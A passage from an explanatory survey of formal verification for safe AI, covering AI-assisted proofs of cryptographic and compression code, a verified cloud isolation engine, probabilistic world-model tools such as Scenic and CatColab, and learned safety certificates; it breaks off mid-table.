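HACMS covered about ten times as much code as seL4 but proved much less about each line. A copter that flew into a wall after a valid command would satisfy all three properties. Jamming the radio wouldn't violate them either, because they don't cover messages that never arrive. The programme chose properties that block common kinds of remote attack, which is a sensible use of limited proof effort. This approach is also easier to apply to old systems. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls it a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

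### Keeping the good parts of a failed proof

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the labour of such proofs with a language model. Models often write a whole proof at once and get part of it wrong. The proof assistant Coq (now named Rocq) stops at the first error, so the user doesn't learn whether the rest was right.

Suppose a model splits the heater proof at 21 °C, makes a mistake in the heater-on case and gets the heater-off case right. Cobblestone replaces the faulty step and the rest of that case with `admit`, a placeholder for an unproved step, so Coq can go on to check and accept the heater-off case. Cobblestone then keeps the split and the finished case, and tries the heater-on case again as a separate problem.

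The system first tries CoqHammer, a tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, on each problem. If that fails, it has the model generate four new proofs and searches each for usable parts. The solvers can't do induction, but they can often complete the proof once the model has divided the theorem into small enough pieces. Coq then checks the whole assembled proof.

Kasibatla and colleagues randomly sampled 100 theorems from each of four collections of open-source Coq proofs. With GPT-4, Cobblestone proved 48% of the sample from CoqGym, a large set of projects, and 38% of the sample from a verified graph-colouring program. It proved 44% and 43% of the other two samples, which were mathematical. A run cost $1.25 and took 14.7 minutes on average. On CoqGym, that is about $3 per theorem proved, including failed runs. Much of the success came from the solvers, since without CoqHammer the success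 rates on the first two samples fell to 25% and 16%.

The team also gave Cobblestone hints from the existing human proofs. One version received the lemmas the human had used, and another also received the human's opening case split. Between them, these two versions and the unaided one proved 58% of the CoqGym theorems and 55% of the graph-colouring ones. These figures probably overstate how much an engineer's advice would help, because the hints came from finished proofs, which new software doesn't have, and part of the gain comes from having three runs instead of one.

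CoqGym was public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the answers. The graph-colouring project began later, so the 38% result on it is a more reliable figure for software. Across all four samples, Cobblestone proved 39% of the theorems about software and 46% of those about mathematics.

Cobblestone has trouble with theorems whose proofs are long or never divide into cases, because it then has no finished part of the proof to keep. Its results are for benchmark theorems from real projects, where people had already written the code, the specifications and a proof of every theorem.

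### Real code that AI has helped to prove

By the spring of 2026, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the new code correct. Ten agents running autonomously wrote essentially all of the code and the proof for the new version, lean-zip.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. This is a weak specification on its own, because a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The project's other proofs about the compression format, and its test suite, have to rule out such a program. lean-zip is a demonstration and has not replaced the C library, so it does not quite meet the standard for a real-artefact result.

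Microsoft's cryptography library, SymCrypt, is closer to everyday use, since Windows and the Azure cloud service both depend on it. In 2026 the company released complete proofs of two new Rust components, SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that Windows Insider builds, which are preview versions tested by volunteers, already use the verified code.

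The proofs connect a Lean translation of the public standard to a Lean model that a tool named Aeneas automatically generates from the Rust code. ML-KEM, for instance, includes a transformation of 256 numbers that the standard describes with three nested loops. The Lean specification has the same three loops, so a cryptographer can compare it with the standard line by line. Engineers can also run the specification on official test cases. The Rust version overwrites an array in place and uses special processor instructions for speed. The theorem is that, for every array that represents a valid polynomial, the Rust model gives the same mathematical result as the specification.

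AI agents help draft the specifications and write most of the routine proofs, while people review the specifications and the main theorem statements. Microsoft doesn't give the size of the proofs or the agents' exact share of the work. This arrangement addresses the worry that an AI system could prove the wrong thing, because the agents work only on the specifications and proofs, and don't need to change the Rust code. People still have to trust Aeneas's translation and the hand-written models of some processor instructions.

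Specialized AI provers have moved from contest mathematics to software verification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used the provers Aristotle and Aleph on production cryptographic code for an Ethereum Foundation project. Tools such as Aeneas translated the Rust into Lean, existing libraries supplied the mathematical specifications, and the provers completed the proofs.

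Other well-known projects are less informative about AI. Signal and Tor use curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* reports on an effort to verify the library with Verus. The project's progress page lists 84 of the library's 607 functions as specified and 43 as proved. The foundation does not say how much of this work AI did. It also runs a parallel effort to verify the library in Lean, described in Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, partly to learn how to make such work faster and cheaper.

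### Amazon's isolation engine, a comparison case

Specialists used more conventional methods to verify Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart on servers that several cloud customers share. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes 330,000 lines of Isabelle definitions and proofs. Amazon says its engineers used Isabelle's built-in tools and proof automation they coded themselves, and it credits no part of the proof to AI agents. The engine is in use, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has made it available on all servers with its Graviton5 chip, where customers can't switch it off.

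Amazon made the proof manageable by keeping the component small. Its older hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, combined isolation logic with device drivers and business logic. Engineers moved the isolation logic into a new program and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' data. The hypervisor still controls which machines are created and when they run, but only the new program can carry out operations that touch a customer's machine, and it checks every request from the hypervisor.

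Confidentiality was the hardest property to define. Two computers might each have one public and one private number. If both public numbers are 0, an outside observer can't tell the computers apart, even if the private number is 0 on one and 1 on the other. If a program then copies the private number to the public one, the observer can tell them apart and so learns a secret. The theorem is that no step of the engine makes two indistinguishable states distinguishable, except by releasing information that the specification allows it to release.

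The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan (2025) announced the work in *Nitro Isolation Engine* and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In 2026 Becker, Chong and colleagues gave a narrower account, in which the proofs cover the core functions for managing virtual machines, power management and some error handling. Proofs about attached devices and most interrupt handling are still to come.

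A similar design could be useful for AI systems. A company could let a large, unverified AI agent decide what to do and put a small, verified program between it and anything dangerous. The proof would hold however the agent behaved, but someone would still have to specify which requests are safe. This was fairly clear for computer memory but would be much harder to work out for a power grid.

| Software | Size | What the proofs cover | AI's part | In service? |
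|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip (de Moura) | Not stated | Compression and decompression | Code and proofs | No, a demonstration |
| SymCrypt components (Microsoft) | Not stated | SHA-3 and ML-KEM match their standards | Most routine proofs; help with specifications | In preview versions of Windows |
| curve25519-dalek (Beneficial AI Foundation) | 607 functions | 43 functions match their specifications | Not stated | Yes, with most functions unproved |
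| seL4 (Klein), comparison | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 of proof | C code matches the specification | None | Yes |
| Nitro Isolation Engine (Amazon Science), comparison | 330,000 lines of models and proof | Core functions are correct and keep machines apart | None stated | Yes |

### Two faults outside lean-zip's proofs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a test in spring 2026 in which a Claude agent was asked to attack lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. In more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. It did find two faults that the proofs did not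 cover, one of them in lean-zip's own code. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either fault.

Each entry in a ZIP file starts with a header that includes its compressed size. lean-zip's archive parser reads this number and calls Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, to load that many bytes without checking whether the file is that long. If the header in a tiny file gives a size of several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory, fails and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the real one and handles such a file without trouble.

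An even larger claim exposes a flaw in the runtime. To load $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$, because it needs 24 for its own records. The computer stores this sum in 64 bits and discards anything that doesn't fit. If the file claims the largest possible size, $2^{64} - 1$, the sum is

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 = 2^{64} + 23,$$

and only the 23 is left. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes into them. Data from the file spills into neighbouring memory, a buffer overflow of the kind that attackers often use to take control of a program.

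The proofs were correct but covered neither fault. They concern the functions that compress and decompress data already in memory, and the parser that reads the data in had no theorems. The runtime is written in C++, and every proof about a Lean program assumes that it works correctly. The runtime flaw affected all versions of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. The flaw doesn't make false theorems provable, as a kernel bug would, but it can make a program behave differently from the one described in the theorem.

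If the agents had also proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, a ZIP file could not have triggered either fault. The runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs, because only correcting the runtime, or proving something about it, can remove its flaw.

The main theorem applies only to files made by lean-zip's own compressor. An attacker can write a file by hand, so the theorem would not have protected the decompressor from hostile files either. For such files, protection against memory errors comes mostly from the Lean language, which checks or proves that each array access stays in bounds. The fuzzing results are good evidence that this protection works.

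The verified C compiler CompCert has a similar history. Kasibatla and colleagues cite a study that found bugs in every C compiler it tested, including the two most widely used, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. The same study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, according to kirancodes.me. Attackers who know which code a proof doesn't cover can concentrate on that code, and AI agents have made searching it for bugs much easier than it was for the HACMS red team.

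Users therefore need to know which parts of a program the proofs cover. Even the post about lean-zip first describes all the code under attack as verified, including the unproved archive parser. Tegmark (2026) presents tools that display every unproved step and axiom behind a "verified" label and map the dependencies between functions. Such a map would make an unproved parser easy to spot. It would help less with the runtime, which no one had forgotten to list but everyone trusted.

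### Cost and upkeep

The seL4 figures suggest that AI could save the most labour on proofs, because the proof took nine times as much work as the kernel. Microsoft says that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it gives no figures to compare with seL4's 20 person-years, and it has an interest in presenting its method favourably. People still have to choose specifications, review theorem statements and improve the proof tools, and having a model write proofs quickly does not by itself reduce any of this work.

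Verification can also offset some of the effort it requires by letting developers deploy faster code. Amazon's John Harrison proved that a heavily optimized algorithm for digital signatures was correct, which allowed the company to use it on an earlier Graviton chip, where it made signatures up to 94% faster. According to Amazon Science, the code was too delicate to deploy based on testing alone.

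For software that changes often, the effort of keeping a proof valid may matter more than the effort of writing it. Klein found that small optimizations to seL4 needed little new proof. A system call that combined a few existing ones took one day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. But adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof work, about a third of the effort spent on verification up to then.

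The amount of changed code was a poor guide to the effort of verifying a change. One later change, which gave programs a single-use permission to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because the kernel now created and deleted permissions in new places. Some facts the old proof relied on were false there, so the team had to find new invariants and prove them for the whole kernel.

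AI agents should be good at much of this work. When the Rust code changes, Microsoft regenerates the Lean model, reruns the old proofs, and has agents repair those that break. Checking proofs is fast even for a large system. Isabelle can check a quarter of a million lines of the Nitro proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. When a broken proof only needs its steps rearranged, an agent can keep trying until it passes.

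When a code change makes an invariant false, the proof is harder to repair because someone has to find a new invariant that holds. The agents in *SeVerus* were weakest at a related task, proving by induction the few lemmas on which a large proof depended. A repair can also fail because the new code has a bug, so a person should approve any change that an agent proposes to the specification.

### From components to whole systems

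Most of these projects succeeded by keeping the verified part small. Engineers designed seL4 and the Nitro engine for verification from the beginning, and Amazon's engineers excluded several features of Rust from the Nitro engine to make it easier to reason about. Microsoft's engineers, in contrast, write ordinary Rust and rely on the proof tools to handle the difficulties. If that continues to work, verification could spread to many programs whose developers would never rewrite them to make a proof easier.

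Cryptography is an unusually good place to start with verification because its algorithms have precise public standards, its functions are fairly short, and a single mistake can do serious damage. A web browser or a hospital's record system has no comparable standard, so much of the work of verifying one would be deciding what it should do.

*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter issue, warns that venture capital for formal methods won't improve AI security by default, and that people have to direct the new tools at AI security problems. Many companies that build provers will probably sell them for ordinary software quality first. That could still help make AI systems more secure, since they run on the same operating systems and cryptographic libraries as other software.

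A larger project, Signal Shot, aims to verify an entire messaging system, covering both the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation (Lean FRO, 2026). Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has joined Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation in the project. The partners plan to combine Aeneas, Lean's mathematical libraries, its newer automatic proof tools and AI. They will have to show that the protocol is secure, that the code follows it, and that the underlying cryptographic functions are correct. Signal relies on the curve25519-dalek library for some of those functions, and the Verus project reports proofs for 43 of the library's 607 functions.

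## Tools for building probabilistic world models

A compression program's specification concerns only bytes, so verifying the program doesn't require modeling anything outside the computer. An AI system that drives a car or plans a vaccination campaign affects traffic and people, and someone has to describe these mathematically before a verifier can prove anything about the system's effects. Researchers have built several kinds of tools for this. Scenic is used to describe driving scenarios, CatColab lets scientists assemble large models from small ones, and some systems use a language model to write a new probabilistic program for each situation.

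### A room with a window

A world-model tool has to express uncertain dynamics, produce models that experts can read, let people test those models against data, and pass them to a verifier in a form with an exact meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model with enough detail to state the safety specification and a clear account of where its assumptions apply, but they don't ask for a complete model of the world.

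A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it describes a probability distribution over everything that might happen when it runs. A user can condition that distribution on data. The program below, written in WebPPL, models ten minutes in the heated room with the heater off. The room starts at 22 °C, it is 5 °C outside, and someone may have left a window open.

```javascript
var room = function() {
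  var windowOpen = flip(0.1)
  var w = gaussian(windowOpen ? -1 : 0, 0.2)
  var next = 0.9 * 22 + 0.1 * 5 + w
  condition(next < 19.8)
  return windowOpen
}
Infer({method: 'rejection', samples: 1000}, room)
```

The window has a 10% chance of being open. The disturbance `w` averages 0 when the window is closed and −1 when it is open, and `next` is the heater equation from earlier. The query is for the probability that the window is open, given that the temperature has fallen below 19.8 °C. In rejection sampling, the computer runs the program many times, discards every run that doesn't meet the condition, and calculates the fraction of the remaining runs in which the window is open.

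This example is simple enough to check by hand. Without any disturbance the next temperature would be 20.3 °C, so it falls below 19.8 °C only if `w` is below −0.5. The chance of that is 0.62% with the window closed and 99.38% with it open. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{next} < 19.8) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9938}{0.1 \times 0.9938 + 0.9 \times 0.0062} \approx 0.95.$$

An engineer can read this program, object to the 10%, and compare its predictions with a week of thermometer readings. Getting a guarantee is harder, because sampling produces only an estimate. If the engineer deleted the condition and asked how often the next temperature reaches 25 °C, a thousand runs would almost certainly contain no such case. That would justify 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.3%, which is still far above one in a million. A verifier has to calculate or bound the probability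 from the program itself. This is easy for an eight-line program but can be very hard for one with loops and hundreds of variables.

### Scenic and the speed of a bicycle

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for describing the surroundings of cars and robots. A Scenic program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might give a distribution for the gap between cars and choose the location at random from a city's three-lane roads. *Scenic* (2020) defines the exact meaning of a program as a distribution over scenes, where a scene is one arrangement of objects. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that this definition lets a program serve as a precise model of a system's environment. Scenic can also describe how other road users behave over time, while a simulator such as CARLA supplies the physics.

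Few people write Scenic, so researchers have tried to generate it from ordinary language. In *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) presented ScenicNL, a system that turns crash reports into Scenic programs. They collected over 500 reports on autonomous vehicles from California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

The system first has a language model play three crash-reconstruction experts, who debate which objects in the report matter. The model next lists what the report leaves out, such as speeds and weather, and proposes a value or probability distribution for each. It then writes the program one section at a time. The Scenic compiler checks each section, and the model corrects any errors before the finished program runs in CARLA.

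Separating the reasoning from the coding helped models write valid Scenic programs. Fewer than 30 Scenic programs were publicly available for models to learn from, and a plain prompt produced valid code only 1% of the time. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to 11%. The full system reached 90% and took about 110 seconds per program. Scenic experts gave the full system's programs an average of 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, but they rated only programs for the easiest reports, in which a single road user is moving.

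One of the examples shows what such ratings can miss. A cyclist had hit a stationary autonomous car in San Francisco, and the report didn't describe how the cyclist had been riding. The language model filled the gap with `BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)`. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so the average is 36 km/h, which is fast for a cyclist in a city. With a standard deviation of only 1 m/s, the chance that the bicycle is travelling at 18 km/h or less, an ordinary riding speed, is about one in 3.5 million. A test that samples scenes from this program would almost never include a slow cyclist, and no compiler can detect the problem.

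*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) tests the translation into Scenic more closely. It compares machine-written descriptions of 50 crashes with versions that people wrote by hand, and reports an overall accuracy of 99%. This is a kind of expert check, but the descriptions consist of items that a crash report usually states, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road. The result shows that language models can extract facts reliably, but it is much weaker evidence about the distributions they invent for missing facts.

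Complete programs remain harder. In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 scenarios from sources that include American and United Nations vehicle regulations. Their system writes a program in parts and shows the model all the earlier parts before it writes the next. Of its 123 programs, 94 compiled, compared with 37 for a method that assembles stored pieces of code and 20 for one that writes the whole script at once. It scored 58% on a stricter measure, which they call framework accuracy. The 90% for ScenicNL came from different scenarios, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

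*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, describes a simpler procedure in which Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a program in about 30 seconds and people then correct it, typically with minor changes. Correcting the code is not the same as auditing the model, because a programmer who makes the San Francisco scenario run properly could easily leave the cyclist's speed as it is.

Recorded traffic is a better check. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) presents a way to search labelled real-world data for scenes that match a Scenic program. Engineers could search for bicycles near stationary cars and replace the guess with a measured distribution of real cyclists' speeds. The method covers only static scenes, so they would have to get the speeds from the labels or from other data.

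Dalrymple and colleagues cite ScenicNL as an example of how AI could write world models, and place this approach at W2, W3 or possibly W4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. Unaudited programs from the language model reach W2 at best. The programs might reach W3 if traffic experts had checked every distribution, but CARLA's physics would need the same scrutiny, because any conclusion about a crash depends on the simulated brakes as much as on the simulated cyclist.

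### A new model for each question

Scenic can model only scenes and the objects in them, while general-purpose languages such as WebPPL and Gen can express almost any probabilistic model. Gen, introduced in 2019, also lets users program the inference method, which is useful because rejection sampling becomes very slow when most runs fail to meet the condition.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a WebPPL program for each problem. They wanted to explain how people reason about unfamiliar situations, and hypothesized that people build a small model from whatever knowledge seems relevant at the time, rather than keeping one large model of the world in their heads.

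The input is a short story about a sports tournament, with some match results and eight questions. Llama 3.1 70B first translates the results and questions into code that refers to undefined functions, such as an athlete's strength. It then writes down background knowledge in English, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it writes the missing functions. The system keeps the first program that runs and answers the questions by rejection sampling.

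In the hardest experiment, the researchers asked 20 people to invent new details that would change their predictions. One wrote that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and the language model added a variable for the drink that multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. Another wrote that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle, and the language model multiplied that athlete's strength by 0.7 from then on. A hand-written model of the sport would not have had a variable for either detail.

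Across three experiments, the programs' answers matched people's judgements about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other. They generally matched people's judgements better than the same language model's answers did when it wrote no program, and the advantage was largest in the experiment with invented details. The plain language model tended to give too much weight to surprising results. After one unexpected loss, it sometimes rated a fast runner no faster than a slow one, despite contrary evidence from all the other results.

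These results measure how closely the programs match human judgement, not whether they are accurate. People's judgements may match a program in which an energy drink adds 30% to an athlete's strength, but that figure does not come from measurement. Wong and colleagues leave testing whether the programs are correct to future work. They also mention concurrent projects in which language models write statistical models to explain data. That aim is closer to what a verifier needs, because such a model can be checked against data and found wrong.

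The researchers read some of the programs and found mistakes. In one story, a team's average speed decided the race, but the program didn't always use an average. The language model also failed to represent that an injury affects only later matches until the researchers gave it a small library of functions for "before" and "after". Errors like these are fairly easy to see in a short program, an advantage over a neural network that predicts results directly.

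A subtler problem is that the programs were too similar. An engineer might generate ten programs as world models and accept an AI system only if it is safe in all of them. If all ten come from one language model and copy the same example in its prompt, they may share the same mistake. Checking the system against all ten would then make the engineer more confident without strengthening the guarantee.

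This system fits W2 well because the researchers could compare its output with models they had written by hand for each sport. Nobody audited the programs as fully as W3 requires.

### Epidemics in CatColab

CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a shared online environment where people build models themselves by drawing diagrams in one of several formal notations. The software derives equations and simulations from the diagrams.

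Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) added one of these notations, the Petri net, and the ability to reuse one model inside another. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put them into others. In the standard model of an epidemic, the places are the susceptible, infected and recovered groups, and the tokens are people. The "infect" transition takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people, and "recover" moves an infected person to the recovered group.

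Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) shows how to extend this model without redrawing it. The user imports the epidemic as a component, adds a place for vaccinated people, and adds a transition that moves people there from the susceptible group. CatColab can then display the equations it derives. With rates $\beta$ for infection, $\gamma$ for recovery and $\nu$ for vaccination, they take the following form:

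$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I - \nu S, \quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \quad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I, \quad \frac{dV}{dt} = \nu S.$$

An epidemiologist could quickly see that in this model, only susceptible people get vaccinated, whereas a real clinic would also vaccinate many who had recovered without knowing they were ill. CatColab can't detect this because the components still fit together. For larger models, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) adds a view that shows which components share which variables, so reviewers can see the overall structure before reading the details. Since that release, users can also compose models in every notation CatColab supports and write their own systems of polynomial differential equations.

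The equations above are deterministic, so they predict that one infected person who would infect two others on average always starts an epidemic. In reality, that person might recover before infecting anyone, and in a model that follows individuals, the outbreak dies out by chance about half the time. CatColab has been able to simulate Petri nets this way since version 0.4, which Topos Institute describes as the tool's first stochastic analysis.

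The same version can check whether a Petri net can reach a given state from its starting point. This is closer to verification than anything in the two experiments with language models, but it doesn't measure how likely that state is. For example, the epidemic model can reach a state where the whole town is infected at once, because "infect" could happen every time before anyone recovers. Knowing that a state is reachable wouldn't tell a planner whether the hospital has a one-in-a-million chance of running out of beds.

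CatColab's models are at an early stage too. The ones in the release posts are teaching examples, such as a textbook pathway by which a bacterium breaks down glucose, and the posts report no tests of predictions against data. At the start of 2026, Topos Institute wrote that the software was ready for serious conversations with experts in other fields to begin. Its links to more powerful solvers are also still changing. Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes sending a model of a physical system to a separate program, Decapodes, which solved the equations and returned an animation. The June 2026 release has a new connection to such programs but lists Decapodes as a future use.

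It is unclear where such models fall on the W scale. A CatColab model that epidemiologists had fully audited would be at W3, since W4 requires a formal link to physical law, which nobody has for the spread of a disease. Dalrymple and colleagues write that engineers who build world models by hand would reach W4 or W5, but that seems too generous by their own definitions.

### The step to a verifier

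None of these experiments passed a machine-written model to a verifier and obtained a guarantee about an AI system. Elmaaroufi and colleagues say their programs could be used with VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, but report no such analysis. All the measurements are benchmark results, even those based on real crash reports, because no one used the models to make a decision about a vehicle.

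Each tool describes something different, which is part of the difficulty. A Scenic program relies on a simulator for the physics, and the simulator has no formal definition that a prover could use. A WebPPL program has an exact meaning, but people usually get answers from it by sampling. A verifier for a self-driving car would also need a description of the neural network that steers the car, and a certificate that covers the network and the random environment together.

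In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes a common foundation for probabilistic world models. Engineers could express and combine differential equations, Petri nets and random processes in it, and the same system would include specifications and certificates. It would also handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, though all these features are still design goals.

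### Is the world too complex to model?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that better tools may not help if no model can be accurate enough. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and people have the least accurate models of the systems they most want to protect, such as human bodies and societies. Small errors can also grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a more detailed model doesn't always produce better long-range predictions.

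Even a perfect theory of physics would leave much unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to people, which depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical law. Researchers would have to infer those facts from data. Dalrymple and colleagues also believe that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to interpret would amount to artificial general intelligence.

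Their answer is to avoid predicting people where possible. A nondeterministic model lists what a person might do without saying how likely each action is, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever action the person takes. Suppose the tenants of the heated room own a portable electric heater that can add up to 0.4 degrees in ten minutes. In the earlier proof, the highest possible temperature after one step was 24.5 °C. The heater raises that to 24.9 °C, so the room still stays below 25 °C, and nobody needs to predict when the tenants will switch the heater on. If the heater could add 0.6 degrees, the proof would fail because the room could reach 25.1 °C.

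This method works well when the system has a safety margin, but it can rule out useful actions. If a model allows any pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, no car can be proved safe at 50 km/h on a street with a pavement. Engineers then have to exclude some pedestrian behaviour as too unlikely, which still requires evidence about how people behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. One is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is a fair point about prediction, but people may not be able to read the AI system's model, and a verifier may not be able to use it. A safety guarantee also has to cover every route to an attacker's success, while the attacker needs to predict only one.

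Their other reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, although it doesn't show that the explicit assumptions are accurate enough. Engineers who test a car on real roads assume that future roads will resemble the ones they tested on. If they instead prove something about a simulated road, they need a similar assumption and also need the simulation to be accurate, but they can list their assumptions and check them one at a time.

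### How model errors add up

Engineers can include doubts about the model in the guarantee itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe in the model for $n$ steps, then the system is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

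With an error chance $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand per step, the bound over 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so even a flawless proof gives a guarantee of only about 37%. A 99% guarantee over the same period requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000. The heater takes 52,560 steps in a year, so a 99% guarantee for a full year requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in five million.

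The formula can overstate the risk, because a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. A model that predicts 21 °C when the room is at 20 °C is wrong, but the room is still safe. The 37% is therefore a lower bound on safety, and the system may fail less than 63% of the time.

The formula also requires the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, to be at most $\varepsilon$. Knowing only that each step has an overall error chance of 0.001 is not enough. Engineers also need to know why the model might fail, because that affects how errors are spread over time. If the model is wrong at exactly one of the 1,000 steps, chosen at random, an error is certain and the guarantee falls to zero. If it instead has a 0.1% chance of being wrong throughout and is otherwise right throughout, the guarantee is 99.9%.

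Monitoring the system while it runs, as suggested for the heater, can reduce the effect of these errors. Ammann, who answered critics of guaranteed safe AI in January 2025, includes monitoring in the 2026 plan. If a monitor caught 99 of every 100 errors in time for the system to switch to a safe mode, the chance of an uncaught error would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 per step, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 99%. A self-driving car can often pull over when the road stops matching its model, but a power grid has to keep running, so its engineers would need a model that is wrong much less often.

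## Learned certificates for systems with neural networks

If a trained network replaces the heater's simple rule, the verifier needs a certificate instead of the two-case proof. For a system that changes over time, the certificate is usually a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. If no single step can increase $V$, then $V$ never rises above its starting value, so checking single steps is enough to constrain the system's whole future. Researchers now train neural networks to propose such functions.

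### Proposing a function and checking it

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles to a resting point. The function is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. No general method exists for constructing Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, automated the search for a Lyapunov function with a loop. A learner trains a small network to meet the conditions at randomly sampled states. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains the network again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid Lyapunov function, regardless of how it was trained.

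One of their test systems has two variables:

$$\dot{x} = -x + xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -y.$$

The learner might first propose $V = x^2 + y^2$. Its rate of change is $-2x^2 + 2x^2y - 2y^2$, which is +192 at the point $x = 10$, $y = 2$, so the solver can return that point as a counterexample. After more training, the learner might propose $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$, which decreases everywhere within a distance of 100 from the origin, except at the origin. In the paper's own run on this region, the loop needed three rounds and two counterexamples, with a network of two hidden neurons.

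The certificate guarantees that the system stays inside the region only if $V$ starts below 10,000. The starting points that meet this condition form a thin ellipse that extends to 100 in the $x$ direction but only to 2 in the $y$ direction. The point $x = 50$, $y = 10$ is inside the region but outside the ellipse, and a system that starts there travels out to about $x = 40{,}500$ before it returns to the origin. The certificate doesn't cover what happens outside the region, so an engineer who has to keep a machine within limits would have to use the ellipse rather than the whole region.

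The team certified all four of its test systems, which had two or three variables each, in 0.29 to 33 seconds. In the slowest case, checking took all but 0.16 seconds of the total. In a separate test with larger networks, every run with two hidden layers timed out on the two largest regions. The neural network served only as the certificate, and none of the systems contained one.

### A bound on the chance of failure

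When disturbances are random, $V$ can rise on an unlucky step, so the certificate has to limit the average change in $V$ instead. Suppose that $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average in one step from any safe state. Then the chance that the system ever reaches an unsafe state from $x$ is at most $V(x)$. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale.

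To prove this, freeze the system as soon as it becomes unsafe, and look at its state $X_n$ after $n$ steps. The expected value of $V$ is still at most $V(x)$, because no step raises it on average and freezing leaves it unchanged. But $V$ is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 in all the others, so its expected value is also at least the probability of having become unsafe:

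$$P(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps}) \le E[V(X_n)] \le V(x).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound holds however long the system runs.

Take an invented cleaning robot in a corridor with positions 0 to 5. The charger is at 0, where the robot stops for good, and a flight of stairs begins at 5. At each step the robot moves one place towards the stairs with probability 1/3 and one place towards the charger with probability 2/3. One certificate is $V(i) = i/5$. It equals 1 at the stairs, and its expected next value is $(i - \tfrac13)/5$, slightly less than its current value. Another is $V(i) = 2^i/32$, because

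$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{i+1} + \tfrac23 \cdot 2^{i-1} = 2^i.$$

The exact probability of falling is $(2^i - 1)/31$, which also meets the conditions.

| Starting position | Bound from $i/5$ | Bound from $2^i/32$ | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
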